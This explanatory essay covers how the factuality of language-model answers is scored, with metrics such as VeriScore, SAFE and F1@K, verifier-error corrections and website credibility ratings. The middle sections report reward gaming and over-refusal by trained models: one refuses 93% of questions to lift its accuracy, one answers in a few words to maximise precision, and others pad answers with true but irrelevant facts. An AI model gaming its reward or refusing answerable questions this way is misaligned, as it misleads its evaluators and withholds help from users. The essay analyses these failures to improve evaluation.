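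VeriScore, Song and colleagues' alternative, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. VeriScore skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifier up to ten results. Three raters compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

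VeriScore's verifier labels every claim supported or unsupported, and the evidence rarely contradicts the unsupported ones. When annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found support for 176, a contradiction for 9 and no clear answer for 135, so only 6% of the claims without support were contradicted.

The number of claims also depends on the program. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE and VeriScore on the same answers. SAFE produced an average of 94 claims per answer, and VeriScore produced 34. Splitting the same answer more finely can raise its share of supported claims, because it can add trivial claims, which are usually true.

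### Precision, recall and K

The share of supported claims is a precision. It falls when an answer includes a bad claim but not when it leaves out a good one, so a model can reach 100% by stating one safe fact. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target, K. For an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T*,

P = *S*/*T*, R = min(1, *S*/K), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

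F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is 0 if the evidence supports none of the claims. An answer with 28 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 12/28, or about 0.43. With K = 20, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.50. With K = 12, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.60. F1@K isn't a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it.

As long as *S* is below K, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + K), so adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever the chance that the evidence supports it is greater than half the current F1. With K = 20, the answer above would gain on average from any claim with more than a 25% chance of support, so a high K rewards guessing. With K = 12, the answer has already reached the target, and another claim helps only if its chance of support is above about 43%, the answer's current precision.

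Song and colleagues set K for each subject to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, so a model's score depends on how much the other models write. The researchers acknowledge that F1@K favors longer answers. In their test, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 out of 100, while an earlier version wrote 16 and scored 56.0.

### Five training methods on one base model

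Several research groups have trained models to score higher on such measures and reported large gains. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five of these training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and could not fully reproduce any of the five sets of published results.

In one case an accuracy gain was reproduced, but the model gave fewer correct answers. The released KnowRL model raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7%. This accuracy figure excludes refusals, and the trained model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%. Its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

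Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results with VeriScore. The table gives averages over 490 biographies. The last column gives the precision after another language model removed claims that didn't address the prompt.

| Model | What the training rewards | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | Precision, filtered |
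|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No extra training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | Answers with a larger share of supported claims | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences labeled as factual | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 |
| KnowRL | Correct answers, and refusals over wrong ones | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with a bonus for relevance | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
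| FAITH | Answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it learned to answer in about three words. Its F1 is 0.037, against 0.370 for the base model. Apart from FAITH's gain in precision, the only statistically significant gain on long answers was FactGRPO's on biographies, where F1 after the relevance filter rose from 0.325 to 0.342. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the base model.

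This doesn't prove that the methods can't work, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training steps. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), who developed FactGRPO at Meta, report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that it raised precision by 23.1 points on average over six sets of prompts. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also trained models on a VeriScore reward. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0, while the scores of two of the three Qwen3 models they tried fell slightly.

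### Different scores for the same answers

Amatya and colleagues also rescored finished answers under different rules. Most of these rule changes moved the scores more than any useful gain from training did.

| Rule that changed | What they scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: web search, then the person's Wikipedia article | Base model, biographies, precision | 0.351 | 0.140 |
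| K: 5, then 29 | Base model, biographies, F1 | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Relevance filter: off, then on | Base model, Alpaca-Fact, precision | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| Judge: GPT-4o, then gpt-oss-120b | Base model, TruthfulQA, accuracy | 0.416 | 0.466 |
| Answers without claims: count as zero, then left out | FAITH, Alpaca-Fact, precision | 0.101 | 0.781 |

Changing the evidence source affected the base model most. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, and web search also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Switching from web search to Wikipedia moved FLAME and FactGRPO from below the base model to above it, so a developer who tested only against Wikipedia would have concluded that FactGRPO's training worked.

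Each value of K in the table is the median number of claims in some pool of models that Amatya and colleagues had scored. Changing K mostly raised or lowered the scores without reordering the methods, but it could affect whether a small difference was significant. When they added one more training run to the pool, the median for biographies rose from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant.

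For every model that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. These drops are probably too large, because two human annotators found that the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Using a different judge changed up to a third of the individual labels on TruthfulQA, but the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained. Claim extraction is also unstable. When VeriScore scored the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

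FAITH's score rises from 0.101 to 0.781 on the same 248 answers entirely because answers that contain no claims are treated differently. The two scores imply that only about 13% of its answers contained any claim. The evidence usually supported the claims FAITH made, but a user would rarely have received one. Both scores are correct, but neither is informative without the share of answers that contain no claims.

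The averaging method also affects the score. The base model's 0.351 is the mean of the precision of each answer. Pooling all the claims gives 12.0/27.6, or 0.43, because longer answers then count for more and answers without claims are excluded.

### A reward for true but irrelevant claims

A model trained on a factuality score can learn shortcuts that raise it. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding precision alone made answers shorter, since it is easier to get one fact right than fifty. When the reward also took detail into account, a model added correct facts that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, it said that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

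Their final reward for a correctly formatted answer therefore has three terms:

reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*B*.

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one written by the base model, and 0 otherwise. How well this works depends on the weights λ and μ. In the released configuration, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so relevance and general quality can add at most 0.1.

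With those weights, an answer containing 13 true claims about something else gets 13/14, or 0.93. An answer that sticks to the question and has 12 supported claims out of 28 gets 12/29, or 0.41, and at most 0.51 with the bonus. Amatya and colleagues observed such an off-topic answer in a first run without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The first term of the reward for this answer was 0.93.

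Restoring the relevance term made little difference. The reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, so it did not discourage padding. At least one such claim appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies. That share alone doesn't show that the reward caused the padding, because the other methods that produced long answers had such claims in 36% to 46% of their biographies. The run was also too short to show the effect of more training.

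VeriScore has the same weakness. It counted song titles as separate supported claims, and it treated "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two facts about the same person.

### Giving claims unequal weight

A relevance filter gives each claim a weight of 1 or 0, so all claims that pass count equally, whether they answer the question or add a detail. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that says "nine" and gets everything else right scores about as well as one that says "eight" and swaps two planets in the list.

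To measure the problem, they took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each. They then compared FActScore with VITAL, their own set of measures, which looks only at claims labeled as vital to the question. These are the results for questions with a single correct answer:

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
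|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

The answers had about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers FActScore by about 4.5 points, regardless of its importance. One false claim among the four or so vital ones lowers the share of vital claims that are supported by far more. Neither share accounts for missing facts, because both are calculated only from the claims in the answer. To measure omissions, Wanner and colleagues compiled key facts from reference documents and checked whether the answer contained them. The share of vital facts present fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the most important one was missing.

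The strictest measure, in the last row of the table, flags nearly all the falsified answers but also 45% of the originals. Some of these originals surely contain real errors, but others may have been flagged by mistake, since a verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of true claims would flag about a third of error-free answers with four vital claims.

In these experiments GPT-4o used the question and the list of claims to label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important", regardless of whether it was true. This works best when a question has one answer. For open-ended requests such as biographies, GPT-4o labeled 11 of 29 claims vital, and the share of vital claims that were supported fell by only 7 points when the key fact was wrong, compared with 5 points for FActScore. It isn't clear whether someone's occupation or birthplace matters more in a biography.

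Labels alone also don't determine how much more a vital claim should count. Suppose an answer has 20 claims and only the central one is wrong. If that claim has weight *w* and the others have weight 1, the score is 19/(19 + *w*), which is 0.95 for *w* = 1, 0.79 for *w* = 5 and 0.50 for *w* = 19. Wanner and colleagues don't specify where the weights should come from, but suggest basing them on users' preferences, perhaps separately for each type of question. For example, someone who wants only the number of planets would give "eight" nearly all the weight, but someone learning their order would give it less.

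### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Even with agreed weights, the score depends on the verifier's verdicts, some of which are wrong. In the October 2026 reproduction study, two authors labeled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It therefore rejected many supported claims but accepted few unsupported ones.

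If those rates held for the base model's biographies, the share of claims that the evidence really supports would be

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57.

A reported precision of 35% would then mean that the evidence supports about 57% of claims, so the reported score would be 22 points too low as the probability that a randomly chosen claim is supported. Using the pooled share of 0.43 instead gives 62%.

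The 57% estimate relies on the 97% and 65% rates, which were measured only on claims where the annotators agreed. The verifier may do worse on the others. The rates could also differ for the base model's biographies, because the sample mixed claims from all six models and from two sets of prompts, with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims for each verdict. The annotators judged only whether the retrieved evidence supported a claim, so 57% is still not the share of true claims. The published rates imply that only about 80 of the agreed claims were rejections, and this small number alone puts an uncertainty of about seven points on either side of the 57%.

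There is a further problem with carrying the 97% and 65% over to other answers. Both are rates given the verifier's verdict, and they change with the share of claims that really have support. If nearly all the claims in an answer have support, most of the rejected ones must be mistakes, however good the verifier is. The standard correction therefore starts from the verifier's sensitivity *q*₁, the share of supported claims it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of unsupported claims it rejects. If θ is the real share of supported claims, the verifier will on average accept a share

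*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction whenever a language model grades answers. Its example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the judge accepts 60% of the claims, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. If it accepts 84%, the corrected share is 90%. The raw score is too high in the first case and too low in the second, so the raw scores differ by only 24 points while the corrected shares differ by 40.

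For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel only when the real share is 75%. Cancelling errors can also make a poor verifier look accurate. Min and colleagues report that an automatic version of FActScore came within 2 points of the human scores. One of their verifiers was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT because its errors happened to balance, even though it was worse at judging single claims than another verifier that overestimated both scores. For Perplexity, whose real score was higher, the errors did not balance, and the verifier's estimate was almost 10 points too low.

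People have to estimate the two error rates from labeled claims, which adds uncertainty. With *n* scored claims, *m*₁ labeled claims that have support and *m*₀ that don't, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Scoring more claims shrinks only the first term. For the judge above and a real share of 50%, the margin with 100 labeled claims of each kind is about nine points on either side, even if *n* is very large.

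In the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. Wang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, compared VeriScore with human labels for sentences. Their figures imply an average J of 0.17 to 0.29 for VeriScore, depending on the language model used, and 0.07 for SAFE. On a smaller set of sentences that all the compared methods covered, VeriScore reached 0.49. At a J of 0.25, a one-point error in the raw score becomes a four-point error after correction.

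The correction also assumes that error rates stay the same across sets of claims. The estimate of 57% for biographies implies a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. Applying these to the base model's precision of 0.618 on Alpaca-Fact gives 103%, which is impossible. The audit's figures of 97% and 65% give 73% instead. VeriScore evidently makes different mistakes on the two kinds of question, perhaps because the web has less information about obscure people.

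The verifier's error rates can also differ between models, which is worse for a ranking. Suppose the evidence supports half of the claims of both model A and model B. The verifier has a specificity of 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, because B's wording is closer to that of web pages. The raw scores are 31% and 36%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 59%, which widens the gap from 5 to 9 points even though the true shares are equal.

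Fiedler (2026) found this with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing error rates between models made the better model appear clearly worse in one case. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

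A safer method is to label a sample of claims from every model in the comparison. If annotators find support for 60% of a model's sample, while the verifier accepts 40% of the same sample and 35% of all the model's claims, the simplest estimate of the share supported is 60 + (35 − 40), or 55%. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference in parentheses by a factor that reduces the estimate's variance. Lee and colleagues note that such estimates become biased if the sample differs from the rest of the claims, so the sample should be random. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before sharing error rates between models. The audit of VeriScore had only 50 claims per model, too few to tell a J of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

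## Scoring the source: CRED-1 and Knowledge-Based Trust

SAFE and VeriScore accept a claim when search results support it, whichever websites the results come from. A rating of source reliability lets a verifier give some websites more weight than others. CRED-1, a list of websites with credibility scores, rates each site with a formula that combines its reputation with features such as its popularity. Knowledge-Based Trust, a method Google researchers tried in 2015, estimates how often a site's statements are true.

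### CRED-1's formula

*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merges two public lists of untrustworthy websites. OpenSources.co, which began as a media literacy project, lists 825 domains. The Iffy Index lists 2,040 domains that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organization that rates news outlets, gave low marks for factual reporting. The merged list has 2,672 domains because 193 are on both lists. Browser extensions can use it to warn readers about a site. A domain that isn't on the list counts as unknown, not as reliable.

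The score is a weighted sum of five signals. The most important is the site's category, which is worth 0 for fake, 0.1 for conspiracy, 0.2 for unreliable, 0.3 for satire, 0.5 for mixed and 1 for reliable. The Iffy score is a number between 0 and 1 from the Iffy Index. Formulas supply the other three values:

fact-checks = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(number of fact-checked claims)/1.7)

popularity = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(popularity rank)/6)

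age = min(1, age in years/20).

The table shows a worked example for a mixed domain with an Iffy score of 0.4, five fact-checked claims, a popularity rank of 10,000 and an age of ten years.

| Signal | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Iffy score | 0.400 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Fact-checks | 0.589 | 0.15 | 0.088 |
| Popularity | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
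| Age | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 0.440 |

If a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category. A site that Google flags for malware or phishing scores at most 0.05, but this cap applied to only two domains.

The weights add up to 0.90, so the formula can't give a site more than 0.90, but Loth and colleagues report a top score of 0.962. The released data, hosted on Hugging Face as *CRED 1*, follow the printed weights. For example, a domain with 0.1 on every signal scores 0.09.

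Losing a tenth of the scale doesn't change the order of the sites, but it can change their labels when software applies fixed cutoffs. The project's GitHub page, *CRED-1*, labels scores up to 0.20 "High credibility risk" and scores above 0.50 "Generally considered reliable". A site with 0.55 on every signal scores 0.495 and misses the upper band. Dividing scores by 0.90 would fix this, and would raise the earlier example from 0.44 to 0.49.

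The released signal values differ from the paper's by much more. The file gives "mixed" a value of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so a mixed site with no other data scores 0.18 instead of 0.45 and falls into the high-risk band. A satire site with no other data scores 0.27, which puts invented news above outlets that mix good and bad reporting. The file also gives more popular sites lower popularity values, the reverse of the paper. A site ranked 418th gets 0.1 and one ranked 200,698th gets 0.35, while the paper's formula gives 0.56 and 0.12. The project rescores its domains every week, and the list has changed since the paper, which counts 589 unreliable domains where the GitHub page lists 2,001. A CRED-1 score therefore means little unless its version is given.

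### One rating, counted several times

The five signals are far from independent. In the released rows, the Iffy score depends only on MBFC's rating for factual reporting. The score is 0 for "very low", 0.1 for "low" and 0.2 for "mixed". According to the paper, the same rating also determines the category of the 1,847 domains that are only on the Iffy Index. Category and Iffy score together account for 0.65 of the total weight of 0.90.

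Missing data increase this share. Only 67 domains have any fact-checked claims, and only 26% have a popularity rank. For a domain from the Iffy Index with neither, the weights for both are added to the category's weight. MBFC's one rating then determines 0.85 of the 0.90, or 94%, leaving only small adjustments for age.

The rule for missing signals also has a perverse effect. If fact-checkers had never examined the domain in the example, the weight for fact-checks would go to the category value of 0.5 and contribute 0.075. With five fact-checked claims it contributes 0.088, so being the subject of five fact-checks raises the score. For a mixed site, any number of claims from one to seven gives a higher score than none. For a fake site, whose category value is 0, this holds for up to 50. (The printed formula may contain a slip, since Loth and colleagues give the value for one claim as 0.82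 and the formula gives 1. Adding one to the number of claims would explain the difference and lower the example's total to 0.433.)

Popularity measures the size of an audience, and false stories also attract readers, though a large outlet may have editors and a reputation to lose. Age is no better a guide, since half of the domains with a known age are at least 14 years old. Loth and colleagues themselves conclude that it isn't a strong signal of misinformation. Some blogs are also given the age of their hosting platform. Three WordPress blogs in the released rows all have the registration date of wordpress.com, 3 March 2000.

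Other features of the web help predict how experts rate a site. On CrediNet's *CrediBench Leaderboard*, a model that uses the text of sites and the links between them correctly sorts 83.6% of domains into credible and not credible, compared with 53.0% for always giving the same answer. A model based on search-engine optimization data reaches only 50.0%.

The only validation in the CRED-1 paper is the overlap of 193 domains between its two lists. This shows that two groups distrusted the same sites, but not that a site scored 0.44 is more accurate than one scored 0.30. Pooling more lists would make the ratings less dependent on one organization, though they would still summarize opinions about sites. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* pools dozens of expert lists to rate 24,000 domains.

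A CRED-1 score of 0.44 is therefore a position on a scale, and it would be absurd to read it as how often a source is right. A source that was right on only 44% of yes-or-no claims would be wrong more often than right, so its support for a claim would be evidence that the claim is false. Readers could then use nearly every site that CRED-1 classifies as unreliable as a guide to the truth by believing the opposite of what it published.

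### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines the trustworthiness of a web source as the probability that a fact it gives is correct. One can test this by measuring the share of the source's facts that are correct. The researchers had billions of facts, too many to check by hand, so they estimated the accuracy of the sources and the truth of the facts together.

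Sixteen extraction programs turned the text of web pages into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). These programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained. A model that counted every false triple as the page's error would score many accurate sites as unreliable.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. If each combination of program and page counts as one vote, both countries get 12 votes, because the poor programs often find Kenya where it isn't. The full model breaks the tie by alternating between four steps:

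1. **What does each page state?** Let *R* be the probability that a program finds a triple that is on the page, and *Q* the probability that it reports one that isn't. A program that reports the triple adds ln(*R*/*Q*) to the evidence that the page contains it. A program that doesn't report it adds ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)), which is usually negative. The best program in the example, with *R* = 0.99 and *Q* = 0.01, adds 4.6 or subtracts 4.6. A poor one, with 0.33 and 0.22, adds only 0.4. On one of the Kenya pages, only this poor program reports USA. The total is −9.4, so the page almost certainly doesn't give USA.
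2. **Which value is true?** A page with accuracy *A* adds ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)) to the value it gives, where *n* is the number of possible false values. With *A* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, each page adds 2.7. USA gets 10.8 from four pages and Kenya 5.4 from two. Taking the exponential of each total and dividing by the sum over all eleven possible values gives USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004.
3. **How accurate is each page?** Its new accuracy is the average probability that its facts are true, with more weight on facts that it very probably contains.
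4. **How good is each program?** The results of step 1 give new estimates of *R* and *Q*, and the cycle starts again.

To start the cycle, Dong and colleagues either gave every page an accuracy of 0.8 or estimated each page's accuracy by comparing its triples with Freebase, a public database of facts. The method relies on many pages covering the same facts and on errors being scattered over different false values, because pages that agree are then probably right.

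In July 2014, the researchers' collection had 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. It had fewer than five triples for 74% of web addresses, which is little to judge a source on, so one version of the method pools small sources from the same website. The model scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, each with at least five triples that, by its estimate, the programs had extracted correctly. Just over half of these websites scored above 0.8.

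### Its calibration and its comparison with PageRank

Dong and colleagues measured calibration with what they call weighted deviation, which is like ECE but squares the gaps. They also report the Brier score, which they call square loss.

| Version | Weighted deviation, default start | Brier, default start | Weighted deviation, Freebase start | Brier, Freebase start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages and programs not separated | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.0043 | 0.063 |
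| Full model | 0.042 | 0.105 | 0.0040 | 0.054 |
| Full model with pooling | 0.021 | 0.090 | 0.0039 | 0.059 |

A weighted deviation of 0.021 corresponds to a typical gap of about 14 percentage points, and one of 0.0039 to about 6 points. The starting values therefore mattered more than separating page errors from program errors.

The Brier scores with the default start are poor. Only 11.5% of the test triples were true, so assigning each one a probability of 0.115 would give a Brier score of about 0.102. Two of the three versions did no better than this. The comparison is approximate because the versions left between 5% and 15% of the triples unscored. On this test, agreement between websites was not enough to get good results without outside knowledge about which sites were accurate.

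The Freebase results probably make the method look better than it is, since Freebase also supplied most of the test labels. A triple counted as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and predicate. If Freebase had no value for them, the triple was left out unless it was plainly impossible, such as an athlete weighing over 1,000 pounds. So the test covers facts recorded in Freebase and gives little evidence about obscure ones.

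These tests also concern the probabilities of triples. There was no ground truth for the scores of whole websites, so the researchers compared them with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. On 2,000 random websites, the two scores were almost unrelated. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. This is good evidence against using popularity as a sign of truth, as CRED-1's paper does.

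The researchers then checked 100 websites with a trust score above 0.9, using ten triples from each. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the other 15, twelve had mostly trivial triples, such as a site about Hindi films whose triples gave the films' language as Hindi, and three were off-topic or had badly extracted triples. None failed because of false facts. A site can therefore get a high score from easy facts, and that score then also applies to its harder ones.

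### How copies inflate belief

The vote in step 2 assumes that sources err independently. Suppose three websites date the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault to 1492 instead of 1515, and two of them copied the date from the third. Each site has an accuracy of 0.6, and there are ten possible false values. A site then multiplies the weight of its date by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15, while every other date keeps a weight of 1. One site alone gives 1492 a probability of

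15/(15 + 10) = 0.60.

Counting all three as independent gives

15³/(15³ + 10) = 0.997.

The copies add no information, but they turn a weak belief into near certainty. If a fourth site independently gives the correct year, 1515, the model still assigns 1492 a probability of 0.993 and 1515 only 0.004. In the next round, the model raises the estimated accuracy of the three sites that gave the wrong year and lowers that of the fourth, which makes the error worse.

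*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false stories that spread this way, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, proposed a remedy in 2009. Two accurate sources will often give the same true value, because there is only one. They will rarely make the same mistake independently, because there are many false values to choose from. Shared errors are therefore strong evidence of copying. Let ε be the error rate of the sources, *c* the share of a copier's values that it copies, and *n* the number of false values. The odds that two sources are dependent change as follows:

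- each shared true value multiplies them by (1 − ε + *c*ε)/(1 − ε);
- each shared false value multiplies them by (*cn* + ε − *c*ε)/ε;
- each disagreement multiplies them by 1 − *c*.

With ε = 0.4, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, the three factors are about 1.5, 20 and 0.2. If the probability of copying starts at 20%, two shared true values raise it to 37% and two shared errors raise it to 99%.

The model then gives each copier only 1 − *c* of a vote, because even copiers find some values themselves. In the example, the original site has one vote and each of the two copies has 0.2, for a total of 1.4 votes instead of 3. The probability of 1492 falls from 0.997 to 15^1.4/(15^1.4 + 10), or 0.82. It would fall to 0.60 if the two sites were known to have copied this particular date.

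In the 2009 paper's example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Two copy from a third that is often wrong, and a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Without the copies, the vote gets four right and ties on the fifth. Giving the most accurate source more weight breaks the tie correctly.

But the method depends on identifying which shared values are false, and it does this using the vote that the copies distort. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) describes the usual procedure, which starts with equal accuracy for all sources and recalculates copying, truth and accuracy in each round. If the copied date wins the first vote, it looks like a shared true value, which is weak evidence of copying. The method then has to detect the copying from the sites' other shared errors. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method fails when sources copy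 from a good source, since they then share few errors. These copies mostly spread true values, but they also make the good source's rare mistakes look well confirmed.

Knowledge-Based Trust didn't include copy detection. Dong and colleagues wrote that extending copy detection to billions of web sources was still an open problem, and they listed handling sites that scrape other sites as future work.

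### From a source score to a claim

Newer systems use source scores to choose or weigh evidence for single claims. Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, use one to detect claims that somebody could check. Their program searches the web for names and topics in a statement and scores each snippet it finds:

score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility.

Relevance is the similarity in meaning between snippet and statement, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two. Credibility depends on the type of website, ranging from 1.0 for Wikipedia, Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, followed by government and university sites, down to 0.4 for unclassified domains. GPT-4o receives the three best snippets with their scores and decides whether the statement is verifiable. RAVE's output is therefore not a truth score, since a false statement can also be verifiable.

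A snippet with relevance 0.5 and credibility 1.0 scores 0.70, which ranks it above one with relevance 0.8 and credibility 0.4, which scores 0.64. How much each component affects the ranking depends on how much it varies across the snippets, as well as on its weight. If every snippet has a relevance between 0.7 and 0.8, relevance can change the score by at most 0.06, while raising credibility from 0.4 to 1.0 changes it by 0.24.

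Li and Zubiaga chose the weight of 0.6 by trying values from 0.3 to 0.8 on a separate set of tweets, so it has some evidence behind it, but the credibility values are rules of thumb. The type "established news outlets" seems to depend on words such as "news", "times" and "post". If so, it would also include abcnews.com.co, which CRED-1 classifies as fake.

The gain from the scores was small. On a test of tweets about COVID-19, RAVE was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% with the search engine's own top three snippets and 82.1% without any search. The published figures imply a test set of 251 tweets, so RAVE labeled one more tweet correctly than plain search. On sentences from political debates, RAVE was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.9% for plain search.

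*A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) goes further and lets source scores decide verdicts. Each piece of evidence's score is the average of five signals: a valid digital signature, the source's reputation, how recent the evidence is, how completely its origin is documented, and how many independent sources confirm it. Sources with a common origin don't count as independent, so copies add no support. The verdict depends only on the highest-scoring piece of evidence on each side. The system calls a claim verified if the supporting piece scores above 0.5 and leads the contradicting piece by more than 0.3.

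For the claim that aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug, an entry from the World Health Organization scores 0.765, one from the database DrugBank 0.711 and one from Wikidata 0.402. Only the best score on each side counts, so a thousand copies of the Wikidata entry wouldn't change the result, but one mistake in a highly rated source is enough to verify a false claim if the system finds no contradicting evidence. The system's confidence is the best supporting score divided by the sum of the best scores on both sides. With no contradicting evidence this is always 1.00, whether the support scores 0.765 or 0.51, so it isn't a probability of truth. The system labeled 30 of 50 medical claims verified, 1 falsified and 19 indeterminate, but these counts don't measure how many of the verdicts were right.

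A good source can be wrong on a given claim even if its score is a well-measured frequency. Suppose a website is right on 99% of 900 birthplaces and 59% of 100 population figures. It is 95% accurate overall, but a system that applies 0.95 to its population figures will be badly overconfident. Li and Zubiaga state that their credibility values describe a source in general, not the truth of its individual claims. Conversely, a site on CRED-1's list may publish a correct report.

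A source score is best used as a starting point that other evidence on the claim can change. If two independent sources are each right on 90% of yes-or-no claims and they disagree on one, the probability that the claim is true is 50%, not 90%. Other evidence can't change a starting point of exactly 1. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, warn that a source with an accuracy of 1 gets an infinite vote in their formula. RAVE's top credibility value is therefore unsuitable as an accuracy in such a model.

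### Scoring sources by agreement

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) presents Truthful Text Summarization, a method for search engines that summarize several web pages in one answer. It scores the sources afresh for each question, without a list of trusted sites or known answers. To score a page, a language model summarizes other pages on the question and splits the summary into atomic claims. It then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The claims don't come from the page being scored, so its author can't pick favorable ones.

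The score compares the page with every other page:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims,

averaged over claims and pages. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit. A page that contradicts everything agrees with another such page on every claim, but it also "agrees" when one compares its verdict on one claim with the other page's verdict on a different one. The difference is zero.

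For two pages that take a position on every claim, the expected score is 2π(1 − π)η₁η₂, where π is the share of claims that are true and η is the probability that a page supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. If half the claims are true and both pages are right 90% of the time, η is 0.8 for each and the score is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. An author who misreports what they know lowers η, which lowers the page's expected score. The final summary excludes pages that score below a threshold (0.06 in the experiments), so authors have a reason to be accurate.

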